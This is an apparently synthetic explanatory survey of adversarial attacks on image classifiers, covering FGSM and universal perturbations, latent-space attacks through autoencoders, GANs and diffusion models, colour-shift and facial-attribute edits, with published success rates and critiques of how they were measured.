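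Different perturbations can have similar spectra, because these spectra record how strong each wave is but not where its light and dark parts lie. For example, moving a lattice one pixel to the right changes the perturbation at every dot but leaves the spectrum the same. The experiment therefore shows that the spacing repeats across images, at least for these two networks, but not that the same pixels become lighter or darker each time.

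### Why a linear classifier gives every image the same perturbation

In logistic regression, the whole perturbation repeats exactly. Suppose the classifier tells 3s from 7s using the score w · x + b, where w contains one weight per pixel and b is a constant. With y = +1 for a 3 and y = −1 for a 7, the loss is

J = log(1 + exp(−y(w · x + b)))

Its gradient with respect to the image is

∇ₓJ = −y × p × w

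where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class. The image affects only p, which is a single positive number. It can make the gradient stronger or weaker, but it can't change any of its signs. The FGSM perturbation is therefore

η = −y × ε × sign(w)

which is the same for every 3, and exactly the opposite for every 7. The table shows this for three pixels with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5.

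| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for a clear 3 (p = 0.018) | −0.036 | 0.018 | −0.009 |
| Gradient for a doubtful 3 (p = 0.5) | −1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| FGSM change for any 3 | −ε | +ε | −ε |
| FGSM change for any 7 | +ε | −ε | +ε |

An attack that follows the raw gradient also produces the same pattern each time, only stronger or weaker. Clipping can hide this repetition in the finished images because it removes different parts of the perturbation from each one.

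With ten classes, the repetition is no longer exact, even without hidden layers, because the gradient mixes the weights for all the classes in proportions that depend on the predicted probabilities. A 4 that resembles a 9 gets a different mixture from a 4 that resembles a 1. In deeper networks, the gradient also depends on which hidden units are active. In common networks built from linear pieces, two images that activate exactly the same units pass through the same linear function, so images that activate many of the same units should have similar gradients.

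### Universal perturbations

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single perturbation can change the labels that even deep networks assign to most photographs. The method starts with an empty perturbation and goes through a set of training images. Whenever the current perturbation doesn't change an image's label, the method uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would, adds it to the perturbation, and brings the total back within the norm limit. It repeats this until the perturbation changes the labels of a large enough share of the images.

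The researchers used 10,000 ImageNet photographs to calculate one perturbation for each of six networks, changing no value by more than 10 out of 255. On 50,000 other photographs, these perturbations changed the label in 77.8% to 93.7% of cases, depending on the network. The pattern repeats from one image to the next by design, because the method searches for a single pattern to use on all images. The results show that such a pattern exists and also works on images that weren't used in the search.

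To explain this, the researchers collected the directions of the smallest adversarial perturbations for many images and compared them. In logistic regression, these directions all lie along a single line. In the deep network, they varied more, but many were concentrated in a small subspace. A random perturbation from a 100-dimensional subspace changed the label of about 38% of new images, compared with about 10% for a completely random perturbation of the same length. Different images therefore share weaknesses. They share more than one, since putting the training images in a different order produced clearly different universal perturbations.

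The architecture may also explain why a universal perturbation repeats a motif within the image. A convolution uses the same kernel everywhere, so a small stripe or curl that activates it in one position will activate it in almost any other. Many networks then average their last internal map over all positions. If this map has 7 × 7 positions, activating a unit at one of them changes the average by only 1/49 as much as activating it equally at all 49. Extra copies of the motif don't bring the perturbation any closer to an L∞ limit, so covering the image with them is a good strategy. This is an inference from the architecture, since the success of universal perturbations doesn't show that repeated motifs cause it.

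### Repeated motifs in fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tested the effect of repetition more directly in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*. They generated pictures that look like noise or abstract patterns to people but that a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence. An evolutionary algorithm made random changes to pictures and kept those that raised the classifier's confidence. These fooling images aren't adversarial images in the usual sense, because there is no original with a correct label.

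One version of the algorithm changed pixel values independently. Another used a small network to calculate each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating shapes. For ImageNet classes, the median confidence was 21.59% for images from the first version and 88.11% for images from the second. This difference alone doesn't show that repetition helps, because the second version also makes smooth shapes and clear edges easier for the algorithm to find.

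The researchers therefore removed some of the repeated elements from finished pictures and ran the edited pictures through the classifier again. Its confidence fell in many cases, but usually only slightly. The extra copies contributed to the classification, but a few copies were often nearly enough. Much of the visible repetition probably came from the small network that drew the pictures.

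## How do attacks through a latent space reshape a digit or a face?

An attack through a latent space changes the short list of numbers that a generative model turns into an image, so many pixels change together. A digit's stroke might become thicker, fainter or more slanted, and a face's lighting, smile or apparent age might change. The images have little of the grain that pixel-space attacks leave, but they can be blurry. A large enough change can also turn a 4 into a real 9.

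### Turning an image into a code and back

An autoencoder has two networks. The encoder reduces an image to a code, for example 20 numbers for a digit of 784 pixels, and the decoder produces an image from the code. Training adjusts both networks until the output resembles the input. Because 20 numbers can't store every pixel separately, the code has to capture the main ways in which digits differ, such as their shape, slant and thickness.

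In a plain autoencoder, a code that lies between the codes of two real digits may decode to nonsense. The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), makes this less likely. For each latent number, its encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ, and during training the decoder receives a random value from that range. The decoder therefore learns to draw nearly the same digit from nearby codes.

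VAE training minimises the sum of two terms, which *From the Expectation Maximisation Algorithm to Autoencoded Variational Bayes* (2020) describes as a reconstruction error and a regulariser. The regulariser measures how far each range is from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one latent number, it is

½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and about 3.8 when μ = 2 and σ = 0.1. Storing an image very precisely, or far from zero, raises the loss, so the codes of different images lie close together, with few gaps between them.

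A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns random codes into images but usually has no encoder to turn an image back into a code. To alter an existing digit, an attacker must first find a code that reproduces it.

### Why a small latent step looks smooth

If the attacker changes the code z by a small amount δz, the decoder D draws

D(z + δz) ≈ D(z) + J · δz

Here J is the decoder's Jacobian, not the loss. For a 20-number code and a 784-pixel digit, it has 784 rows and 20 columns. Each column shows how fast each pixel changes as one latent number rises, so it can be displayed as a picture. If a latent number controls thickness, its column would have large values along the sides of the stroke and values near zero elsewhere. *Geometric Decoupling* (2026) estimates these rates in much larger image generators by decoding a latent code before and after a small step, then dividing the difference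 between the two images by the step's size.

The change in the image is the sum of the columns of J, each multiplied by the change in its latent number. An attacker therefore chooses 20 amounts, compared with 784 signs in FGSM. *Pulling back information geometry* (2021) describes the decoder's images as a curved surface, with the columns of J spanning the directions along it. According to *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017), the surface has 20 dimensions if no column is a combination of the others at any code. Otherwise, the attacker has fewer than 20 independent directions at some codes.

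The attacker can restrict the change further by using only the columns that belong to a chosen subset of latent numbers, as *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics* (2024) does. An attack that changes only thickness uses a single column.

The decoder can change an image in only 20 independent directions of the 784-dimensional pixel space, so on average only 2.6% of a random perturbation's squared length lies in those directions.

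The noisy part of the classifier's gradient also tends to cancel out. To find the gradient for a latent number, the attacker multiplies each pixel's input gradient by that pixel's value in the column and adds up the products. Suppose two neighbouring pixels at the edge of a stroke have input gradients of 2 and −1.8. FGSM would brighten one and darken the other. If raising the thickness number by 1 brightens both by 0.5, their contributions to its gradient are 1 and −0.9, which add up to 0.1. Any change to the thickness number brightens or darkens both pixels together.

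The decoder's 20 columns acquire meaningful shapes because it is trained to reproduce thousands of real digits from only 20 numbers each. An untrained decoder also has 20 columns, but they generally don't correspond to changes in handwriting, so having few directions isn't enough to make the changes smooth.

### Large steps, blur and reconstruction error

The approximation holds only near the starting code. With a larger step, J changes, and the image may change class. A latent number with a standard deviation of 1 lies beyond ±3 only about 0.3% of the time, so a code with many such values is unlike almost anything the decoder was trained on. The decoder may then produce a malformed digit or a distorted face.

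Blur can occur without any attack. Suppose the code doesn't record whether a pixel at the edge of a stroke is black or white, and both are equally likely. Drawing it as either one gives an average squared error of 0.5, while mid-grey gives 0.25, so a decoder trained on squared error draws grey. On a face, the same averaging smooths away fine hair and skin texture. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, chose a GAN partly because VAEs tend to produce blurrier images. However, a GAN can produce repeating artefacts of its own, because transposed convolutions in the generator can leave the grids that Odena and colleagues described.

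The encoder and decoder also change the image before the attacker has done anything:

total perturbation = (reconstruction − original) + (attacked image − reconstruction)

If the reconstruction of a digit is off by 0.05 at every pixel, the perturbation has an L2 norm of 1.4 before the attack changes the code. The classifier may also mislabel this reconstruction, so to isolate the effect of an attack, researchers need to know how often the classifier mislabels reconstructions from unaltered codes.

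### Searching around an image's code

Zhao and colleagues trained a GAN on MNIST that generates each digit from a code of 64 numbers, and an inverter, a network that estimates the code of a given digit. They then searched outward from that code. In each round, they tried 5,000 random changes whose lengths fell within a narrow band, starting with 0 to 0.01. They decoded the changed codes and gave the images to the classifier. If every label stayed the same, they moved to the next band. Otherwise, they kept the adversarial image whose code was closest to the original code. Starting with a wide range and then narrowing it was about four times as fast and gave similar results.

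This search needs only the classifier's labels, so it also works on classifiers that have no gradient. The researchers attacked LeNet and a random forest, which combined the decisions of five decision trees. Across 100 test digits, the average latent change was 1.61 for LeNet and 1.24 for the random forest. Two random codes of 64 numbers are typically about 11 apart, so both changes are fairly small.

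LeNet was also more accurate, classifying 98.71% of clean digits correctly compared with 90.45% for the random forest. In tests on 80 other networks, fooling the more accurate ones generally took larger latent changes too. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose using the size of this change to compare classifiers even when no labelled images are available.

The changes are easy to describe in ordinary words. For example, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet classify it as a 3. The researchers ran a small pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question. Participants thought that 88% of the images made to fool the random forest looked handwritten, compared with 71% of those made to fool LeNet. They judged the changes more natural than FGSM's in 78% of comparisons. The researchers warn that their FGSM images may not be representative, because a different ε gives very different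 results.

LeNet's lower score is consistent with larger latent steps doing more damage to the image. Zhao and colleagues assume that a small step preserves the class, and acknowledge that larger ones can produce images that seem to belong to another class. The pilot measured how natural the digits looked, but the reported results don't show how often people still read them as the original digit.

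### Changing one named feature

A random change to all 64 numbers can alter the slant, thickness and shape of a digit at once. In *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried to give each feature its own latent number. They built on the β-VAE, which multiplies the regulariser by a factor β, usually greater than 1. A larger β helps separate features but increases the reconstruction error.

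The training also penalises latent numbers that depend on each other. In addition, it pushes the encoder to produce codes from which a classifier can't predict the digit's class, so that the code describes features shared by all digits. This conflicts with reconstruction, because the decoder needs information about the class to redraw a 7 as a 7. To make the images sharper, the training compares originals and reconstructions using the internal values of a GAN's discriminator.

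The latent code for MNIST had 20 numbers, and Wang and colleagues selected 11 with a recognisable meaning, including thickness, rotation, width and the crookedness of the horizontal stroke. Changing how crooked that stroke was in a 7 could make LeNet mislabel it. The search works outward much like Zhao's, but changes only one latent number at a time. At least 10% of the changes tried within a range must fool the classifier, and the image must also pass a similarity threshold.

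Under these conditions, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time when it changed one specified latent number, and 100% of the time when it could choose any of them. An attack that randomly changed the whole code scored 0%. Wang and colleagues' rule rewards changes that work reliably, whereas Zhao's method needs only one success among thousands of attempts, so the 0% score doesn't mean that random latent search fails. Wang and colleagues also tested values from −10 to 10, and the extremes of that range are far outside the normal distribution that the regulariser favours.

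The same latent change often fools a classifier on several images. Wang and colleagues took changes that had each fooled LeNet on one digit and applied them to other digits of the same class. More than 70% of the changes fooled LeNet on 20% of those digits. The repetition is less visible than in a universal pixel perturbation, because the decoder thickens or bends each digit's own strokes.

Faces vary in too many ways for 20 numbers to describe, so Wang and colleagues trained two linked autoencoders, for example one on ordinary faces and the other on smiling ones. Their shared code consists of 256 maps of 64 × 64 numbers. That is 1,048,576 numbers in total, about 85 times as many as the 12,288 colour values in an image, so the attack is no longer limited by a short code. Instead, it limits the directions of change by adding the same amount to every number in one map. The researchers show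 four maps that change the lighting, smile, beard and age.

Even a natural-looking edit can change the pixels a lot. The table compares the mean squared change per pixel value for Wang's sharpened version with that for FGSM before clipping, where it equals ε².

| | Latent attack | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.01 | 0.0625 (ε = 0.25) |
| Faces | 0.04 | 0.0009 (ε = 0.03) |

On digits, the latent attack changes the pixels less than FGSM does. On faces, its mean squared change is about 44 times as large as FGSM's, although part of that is probably reconstruction error. The average structural similarity to the original faces was 32, where 100 means identical, well below the researchers' default threshold of 52 for a satisfactory image. The change may look like a smile or different lighting, but the image is not a close copy of the original.

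### Drawing a new image from scratch

An attacker can also do without an original image. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used a GAN whose generator receives a label as well as a code. To make a 3 that a classifier reads as an 8, they choose the label "3", draw a random code z⁰, and use gradients to adjust the code until it minimises

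(loss for "8") + λ₁ × (distance from z⁰ beyond a small margin) + λ₂ × (loss for "3" in another classifier)

The distance term keeps the images varied, since the search might otherwise always find the same one. The last term is meant to keep the image a 3, but the researchers turned it off for MNIST by setting λ₂ to 0.

Song and colleagues explain the attack by applying the linear argument for FGSM to the latent space. If the classifier's score depends almost linearly on m latent numbers, changing each by ε in the right direction shifts the score by about ε × m, ignoring the size of the weights. There are far fewer latent numbers than pixels, but each one changes many pixels at once, so it can affect the score much more than a single pixel can.

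The researchers determined each image's correct label by majority vote among five people on Mechanical Turk, who could choose a label or say that the image was not legitimate. In a test on ordinary MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes were correct.

Song and colleagues attacked two certified defences, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Kolter and Wong. A certified defence mathematically guarantees that, for some images, no perturbation up to a given size can change the classifier's label. For each digit class and each defence, they generated 1,000 images that fooled the classifier.

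| Defence | Most that a pixel attack can achieve at ε = 0.1 | Latent attack, all digits | Digit 1 | Digit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 35.0% | 86.6% | 48.3% | 96.8% |
| Kolter and Wong | 5.8% | 88.8% | 57.3% | 96.3% |

Every image in the test already fooled the classifier, so the latent attack's success rates measure how many of the images people read as the intended digit. The low rates for 1 are plausible, because a 1 is so simple that a small extra bar or bend can turn it into another digit. The researchers point out that the high rates don't break the guarantees. The guarantees cover only small perturbations of particular images, and these images are entirely new.

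Pixel attacks can reach similar success rates if they are allowed to change the image more. When Song and colleagues increased PGD's ε to 0.31, it succeeded 86.0% of the time against the defence by Raghunathan and colleagues. They then showed people an attacked digit next to an ordinary one and asked which was artificial. The latent images were harder to spot, but people still picked them out 76.8% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the PGD images and 50% for guessing. Against Kolter and Wong's defence, with ε = 0.2, the figures were 78.2% for the latent images and 87.6% for the PGD images.

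The researchers also attacked adversarially trained networks, this time choosing the wrong label in advance. People accepted 85.2% of the MNIST images, 84.2% of the SVHN images and 91.1% of the CelebA images, where the classifier had to tell men from women. These rates are based on majority votes, which can include disagreement. All five people agreed on about 55% of the CelebA images.

Adding a small pixel perturbation of up to 0.03 per value to the generated images raised the SVHN figure to 91.6% but lowered the CelebA figure to 86.7%. The perturbation may also add visible grain, which the latent attack alone could avoid.

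Many of the mistakes depend on the particular classifier. Song and colleagues tested other networks on the MNIST images that had fooled the adversarially trained network and that people had accepted. A network with the same architecture but ordinary training labelled 95.1% of them correctly. The certified defences labelled 77.1% and 84.3% correctly, still clearly below their accuracy on ordinary digits.

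### Mixing in the second most likely class

Upadhyay and Mukherjee (2020), in *Generating Out of Distribution Adversarial Attack using Latent Space Poisoning*, start from an existing image and move its code towards another class. They use a VAE whose code has a continuous part, suited to features such as slant, and a discrete part for separate categories. Their attack works as follows:

1. Encode the training images and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the codes for each class.
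2. Give the image to a substitute classifier and find the second most likely class. For a 4, the scores might be 0.7 for "4" and 0.2 for "9".
3. Create a new code from the statistics of that second class. A small network chooses the noise η based on the original code:

   z′ = μ + η × σ

4. Mix the original code z with the new one, using the weights a and b, and decode the result:

   mixed code = a × z + b × z′

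Suppose one latent number is 1.0 for the original 4, and across the 9s it has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. With η = 0.5, the new value is −0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.3. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the mixed value is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × (−0.3) = 0.36. The attack does this for the whole code, including the discrete part.

The network that produces the noise is trained on a loss with three terms. A cross-entropy term raises the second class's score until it at least matches the original class's. A distance term, measured with the L2 or L∞ norm, keeps the new image close to the original. A structural term penalises differences in brightness, contrast and local pattern, which should discourage abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The attacker doesn't need access to the target classifier, because the substitute provides the scores.

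This loss doesn't measure whether a person would still see a 4. The cross-entropy term can fall because the substitute classifier makes a mistake or because the decoder closes the top of the 4, turning it into a 9. Upadhyay and Mukherjee say that the second class may visibly appear in the image, and describe the adversarial images as a hybrid of two classes. If the image has become a 9 and the target classifier labels it "9", the classifier is right, but a comparison with the original label would count the attack as a success.

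The weights make this a serious concern. On MNIST, with b = 0.8, the target classifier's accuracy under attack was about 70% at a = 0.6 and 60% at a = 0.1. It fell to about 50% at a = 0 and b = 1, which matches the success rate in the paper's main results. At a = 0, the mixture no longer includes the original code, which affects the image only through the choice of noise. The strongest published result may therefore come from the setting that preserves the least of the original digit. The paper shows human labels for example images, but its success rates are based on the classifier's predictions.

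### Comparing the mixing attack with PGD

Upadhyay and Mukherjee compare their success rates with published figures for PGD. The three figures match those that Song and colleagues give, except that the values for SVHN and CelebA appear to be swapped.

| | Mixing attack | PGD, according to Upadhyay and Mukherjee | PGD, according to Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (ε = 0.3 for PGD) | about 50% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
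| SVHN (ε = 0.03 for PGD) | about 80% | 20.5% | 59.9% |
| CelebA (ε = 0.03 for PGD) | about 46% | 59.9% | 20.5% |

PGD beats the mixing attack on faces in the figures printed in the later paper, but with Song's figures, the mixing attack is ahead on all three datasets. Song and colleagues ran the SVHN and CelebA tests themselves, so their figures are more likely to be correct.

Even with the corrected order, these figures don't show that the mixing attack is stronger. The defended networks were trained to resist small pixel changes, and PGD could make only small changes, while the mixing attack had no such limit. The PGD figures for SVHN and CelebA also come from different networks than those Upadhyay and Mukherjee attacked.

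The mixing attack's SVHN figure probably also includes mistakes unrelated to the attack, since the network mislabelled about 15% of clean images and reconstruction may have added more errors. But the mixing attack had a harder task than PGD in one respect, because it had no access to the target network's gradients. It also had much more freedom to change the image, which made its task easier.

The MNIST networks that Upadhyay and Mukherjee call "certified" are defended by the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which doesn't prove that every attack within the limit will fail. Fooling these networks with a latent attack therefore doesn't defeat a certified defence.

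### Training the classifier together with the attack

Some later success rates are even harder to compare. Shukla and Banerjee (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, report that 92.86% of targeted attacks and 90.83% of untargeted ones succeed on MNIST. Their generator encodes a digit and generates an altered version, with a penalty for each pixel that differs from the original. The network it has to fool is its own discriminator, which is trained at the same time.

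The discriminator learns to label real digits correctly and to give the generator's digits the wrong label that the attacker wants. The generator may therefore need to leave only a slight mark that the discriminator can recognise, which would help keep the altered digits close to the originals.

This training also makes the classifier worse at labelling clean digits. Its average accuracy on them was 88.80% in the targeted experiments and 86.18% in the untargeted ones. When the target was "6", it labelled only 54.14% of real digits correctly. Zhao, Wang and Song attacked classifiers that were already trained, so their images had to exploit mistakes that the attacker hadn't trained into the classifiers.

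## How do attacks edit colour, facial attributes and whole photographs?

Attackers can recolour a photograph, edit a named feature of a face, or alter the whole picture with a modern image generator. These edits often change pixel values far more than a pixel-space attack does, but they change neighbouring pixels together, so they usually leave little grain. People may still notice the edits if, for example, skin turns green or the background changes.

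### Shifting hue and saturation

In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) fool classifiers by changing the colours of the whole image. They describe each pixel by its hue, saturation and value instead of its red, green and blue levels. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, which runs from red at 0 through green and blue back to red at 1. Saturation is the strength of the colour, where 0 means grey. Value is a measure of brightness, equal to the largest of the pixel's red, green and blue levels.

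The attack adds the same random number to every pixel's hue and another to every pixel's saturation, and leaves the value (brightness) unchanged. It makes up to 1,000 attempts per image, and each can shift the hue by any amount. The first attempt changes only the hue, and later ones allow larger and larger changes in saturation, so the search tends to find images with a small saturation change.

If a light brown pixel with the colour values (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) sits next to a dark brown one with (0.4, 0.2, 0.1), shifting both hues by a third of the colour wheel gives a light green (0.2, 0.8, 0.4) and a dark green (0.1, 0.4, 0.2). The light pixel's red value falls by 0.6, but each of its colour values is still twice that of the dark pixel, so the edge between them remains. If each pixel had its own random hue shift, the image would be full of coloured noise.

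Hosseini and Poovendran rely on people's "shape bias", the tendency to name objects by their shape more than their colour. But keeping the value fixed doesn't fully preserve how light or dark a colour looks. Pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 1, although yellow looks much lighter, so a large hue shift can weaken some edges.

They tested the attack on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
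|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 trained on colour-shifted images as well | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The attack fooled VGG16 on about 94% of the images the network had classified correctly. Adversarial training against small pixel changes gave almost no protection. Targeted attacks succeeded 35.4% of the time, which is high for a search over only two numbers.

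The attack doesn't check whether a colour suits the object, so it can produce an implausible purple frog as well as a plausible purple truck. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) object in *Demiguise Attack* that people easily notice many of these colour changes. Their attack penalises differences in a trained network's internal values instead of pixel differences, and its large changes can resemble a shift in lighting or contrast.

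Other colour attacks restrict the recolouring. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes one attack that first divides the picture into meaningful regions and another that learns a single colour transformation for all pixels. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) guides the recolouring with a library of colour distributions. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such images on people, includes the original hue-and-saturation attack as its simple case.

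### Confining the search to facial attributes

In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019), the attacker can change only chosen attributes of a face, such as glasses or age. Most of the experiments use Fader Networks, which are autoencoders that edit faces. Training keeps information about an attribute such as glasses out of the encoder's output, so the decoder must take it from a separate number. Changing that number adds or removes the glasses.

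To attack a classifier, Joshi and colleagues keep the code fixed and calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the attribute numbers alone. They adjust these numbers, decode the face again, and repeat until the classifier's label changes. Because the attacker controls only a few numbers, the search can't add an arbitrary pattern of specks to the face.

They attacked a classifier that labelled CelebA faces as male or female with 99.7% accuracy. The table shows some of the results on 500 faces. For comparison, they tried ten random settings of the attributes for each face and kept the one with the highest loss.

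| Attributes | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Age, chubbiness and pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Five attributes, with AttGAN | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| Six attributes, with AttGAN | 39.4% | 40.4% |

Adding attributes often made the attack stronger, but its strength also depended on the generator. Changing five attributes with AttGAN, another face editor, was less effective than changing only the nose with a Fader Network. In the AttGAN test, random settings did much better than the gradient search, which probably got stuck. For a simplified linear classifier, Joshi and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error rate that depends on the number of attributes rather than the number of pixels.

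They also compare their attack with pixel-space attacks at ε = 1.74. Accuracy was 91.6% under FGSM, 26.2% under PGD and 0% under Carlini and Wagner's attack. This ε is larger than the range from 0 to 1, so the pixel values probably ran from −1 to 1. On that scale, an attacker could turn white nearly black. The weak results for FGSM and PGD therefore reflect how those attacks searched more than the limits of pixel changes.

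The accuracy figures treat the original label as correct, whatever the edited face looks like. This is questionable in the AttGAN tests, where the classifier distinguished men from women and one of the attributes was a moustache. Visible damage didn't guarantee a successful attack, as the classifier correctly labelled some faces with severe artefacts.

### Mixing a face with its edited version

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, give the attacker more freedom. They use a face editor called StarGAN to create a second version of a photograph with one attribute changed, such as blonde hair instead of black. They then mix the two versions inside the generator, where each consists of a large set of internal values:

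mixed value = β × original value + (1 − β) × edited value

Each internal value has its own β between 0 and 1. A penalty on differences between neighbouring βs keeps the mixture smooth.

The target is a face verification network, which accepts two photographs as the same person if its internal descriptions of them are similar enough. The attacker tries to make a face pass for a specific other person. Qiu and colleagues tested 17 attribute edits for each of 1,280 people from CelebA, and counted an attack as successful if any edit worked.

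When a single number controlled the strength of the whole edit, only 0.08% of attacks succeeded. When each internal value had its own mixing weight, β, all of them did. At a stricter threshold, where the network wrongly accepts only one in 10,000 pairs of different people, the success rates were 0% and 99.45%. Dyeing someone's hair or adding a smile therefore almost never made them pass for the target. The attack works because it has many separate mixing weights, while the chosen attribute helps determine where the changes appear. Carlini and Wagner's attack instead spread its changes evenly over the image.

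Success still depended on the attribute at the stricter threshold. Edits that slightly opened the mouth or arched the eyebrows succeeded less than half the time, while edits involving pale skin or glasses succeeded more often. The images also fooled the commercial service Face++ in 67.7% of attempts, compared with 56.1% for the best pixel-space attack in the test.

The edited faces looked somewhat better than the pixel-space ones but still had clear flaws. In a study, 77 participants picked SemanticAdv's images as reasonable-looking in 39.1% of trials and those from Carlini and Wagner's attack in 30.3%, where random choice would give 50%. Qiu and colleagues made these images for an even stricter threshold, which probably required larger changes.

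### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates pictures by gradually removing noise. During training, developers mix images with different amounts of random noise, for example 0.8 × image + 0.6 × noise, and a network learns to estimate the noise. The model then starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the estimated noise until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion, a widely used model, does this in the latent code of an autoencoder, then decodes the result. To edit a photograph, an attacker can encode it, add some noise and let the model remove the noise.

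An attacker who adds too little noise can hardly change the content, and one who adds too much loses the original image. According to *IDATA* (2026), the early denoising steps set the overall content and the later ones restore fine detail. Attackers often run only about the first tenth of the noising process, partly to keep the gradients stable.

An attacker can alter the noisy code before denoising begins, steer it during denoising, or retrain part of the denoising network. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection*, steer the code during denoising. Their method, DiffAIM, first calculates the noise values that would let the model reproduce the original face. It then repeats these steps:

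1. Estimate the finished code from the current noisy one and decode it into a face.
2. Measure how closely face recognition networks match this face to the target person.
3. Calculate how to change the noisy code to make the match closer.
4. Add this change and continue denoising.

DiffAIM does this only in the later steps, to protect the image's quality. The researchers also tried pushing the face directly away from its original identity in the recognition networks, but this often caused visible artefacts, so they instead push apart the denoising network's internal values for the original and altered faces.

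Denoising helps explain why the result has coherent texture instead of grain. After each change to the code, the remaining denoising steps tend to remove whatever the network identifies as noise. A change can affect the classifier only if it remains after those steps and the decoder, so the search should favour changes that resemble hair, skin or lighting.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) suggests the same reason for its results. It attacks eleven classifiers on photographs similar to ImageNet's, using only the classifiers' output scores. With 60 queries per active denoising step, the strongest version lowered average accuracy to 21.3%. The paper measures image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images using a trained network's internal values. Lower is better, and the new attacks scored between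 57.6 and 62.7, slightly better than the best earlier attack's 64.8.

### Results on faces

*DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) steers Stable Diffusion by training a small set of additional weights for each pair of faces. It alters the code of the whole photograph, because attacks that change only a masked region often leave halos around it. Ahmadieh and Karimian tested 1,000 faces from each of the CelebA-HQ and FFHQ collections on four recognition networks. For each target network, they used the other three to create the images.

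The table compares their attack with earlier ones. The last two columns show similarity to the original, and higher is better. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the average squared change per pixel, and structural similarity (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and pattern.

| Attack | Success rate | FID | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM (pixel noise) | 50.0% | 38.73 | 33.21 | 0.924 |
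| Adv-Diffusion | 57.1% | 22.58 | 28.85 | 0.805 |
| DiffAM (make-up) | 74.5% | 26.10 | 20.53 | 0.886 |
| Adv-CPG (portraits) | 79.7% | 26.07 | 29.99 | 0.897 |
| DiffAIM | 82.9% | 23.23 | 25.39 | 0.739 |
| Ahmadieh and Karimian | 84.9% | 27.58 | 24.54 | 0.961 |

Ahmadieh and Karimian's attack has the highest average success rate, although DiffAIM did better on FaceNet, one of the four networks. Its images have the best SSIM, but only the pixel-noise attack has a worse FID, and only the make-up attack has a worse PSNR. Their PSNR of 24.54 corresponds to a typical change of about 15 out of 255 per colour value, compared with about 6 for TIP-IM. Broad changes in brightness or colour could explain why the pixels changed so much while the local structure stayed similar.

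Ahmadieh and Karimian describe the faces their attack produces as indistinguishable from genuine photographs, but these scores can't establish that. The scores also don't show whether a friend would still recognise the person. The attack deliberately moves the face towards another identity, so a large enough change could make it look like someone else to people too.

### Latent Magic

An attacker can also use Stable Diffusion's autoencoder without any denoising. Zheng (2023), in *Latent Magic*, encodes a photograph, follows the classifier's gradient through the decoder for 30 steps, and decodes the altered code. He tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and compared it with PGD:

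| | ConvNeXt | FocalNet | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 83.7% | 84.7% | 74.1% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 1.1% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Accuracy under the latent attack | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Zheng's quality score, PGD | 22.5 | 14.8 | 21.7 |
| Zheng's quality score, latent attack | 153.8 | 149.8 | 225.3 |

The two attacks were about equally effective against the networks they were made for, but the latent images transferred better to other networks than PGD's did. For example, latent images made for ConvNeXt reduced ResNet101's accuracy to 39.0%, while PGD's reduced it to 55.7%.

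The large gap in quality scores is less convincing, and Zheng himself says that the comparison isn't entirely fair. His Similarity-Delta Measure increases with the loss of accuracy and decreases with the loss of structural similarity. For PGD, he measures the lost similarity from the original photograph, but for the latent attack he measures it from the level that remains after encoding and decoding without an attack. Suppose the autoencoder alone lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.80, and the attack lowers it further to 0.76. The latent attack's loss is then 5%, while PGD's would be 24% for the same final similarity. If both attacks reduced accuracy equally, the latent attack's score would be almost five times as high.

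### Lost detail and altered content

The autoencoder can remove a lot of fine detail. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues encoded and decoded 256 × 256 photographs without attacking them. The average SSIM was only 0.84, and the PSNR of 25.98 corresponds to a typical change of about 13 out of 255 per colour value. An attack through this autoencoder therefore starts with an image that already differs from the original more than many pixel-space attacks allow.

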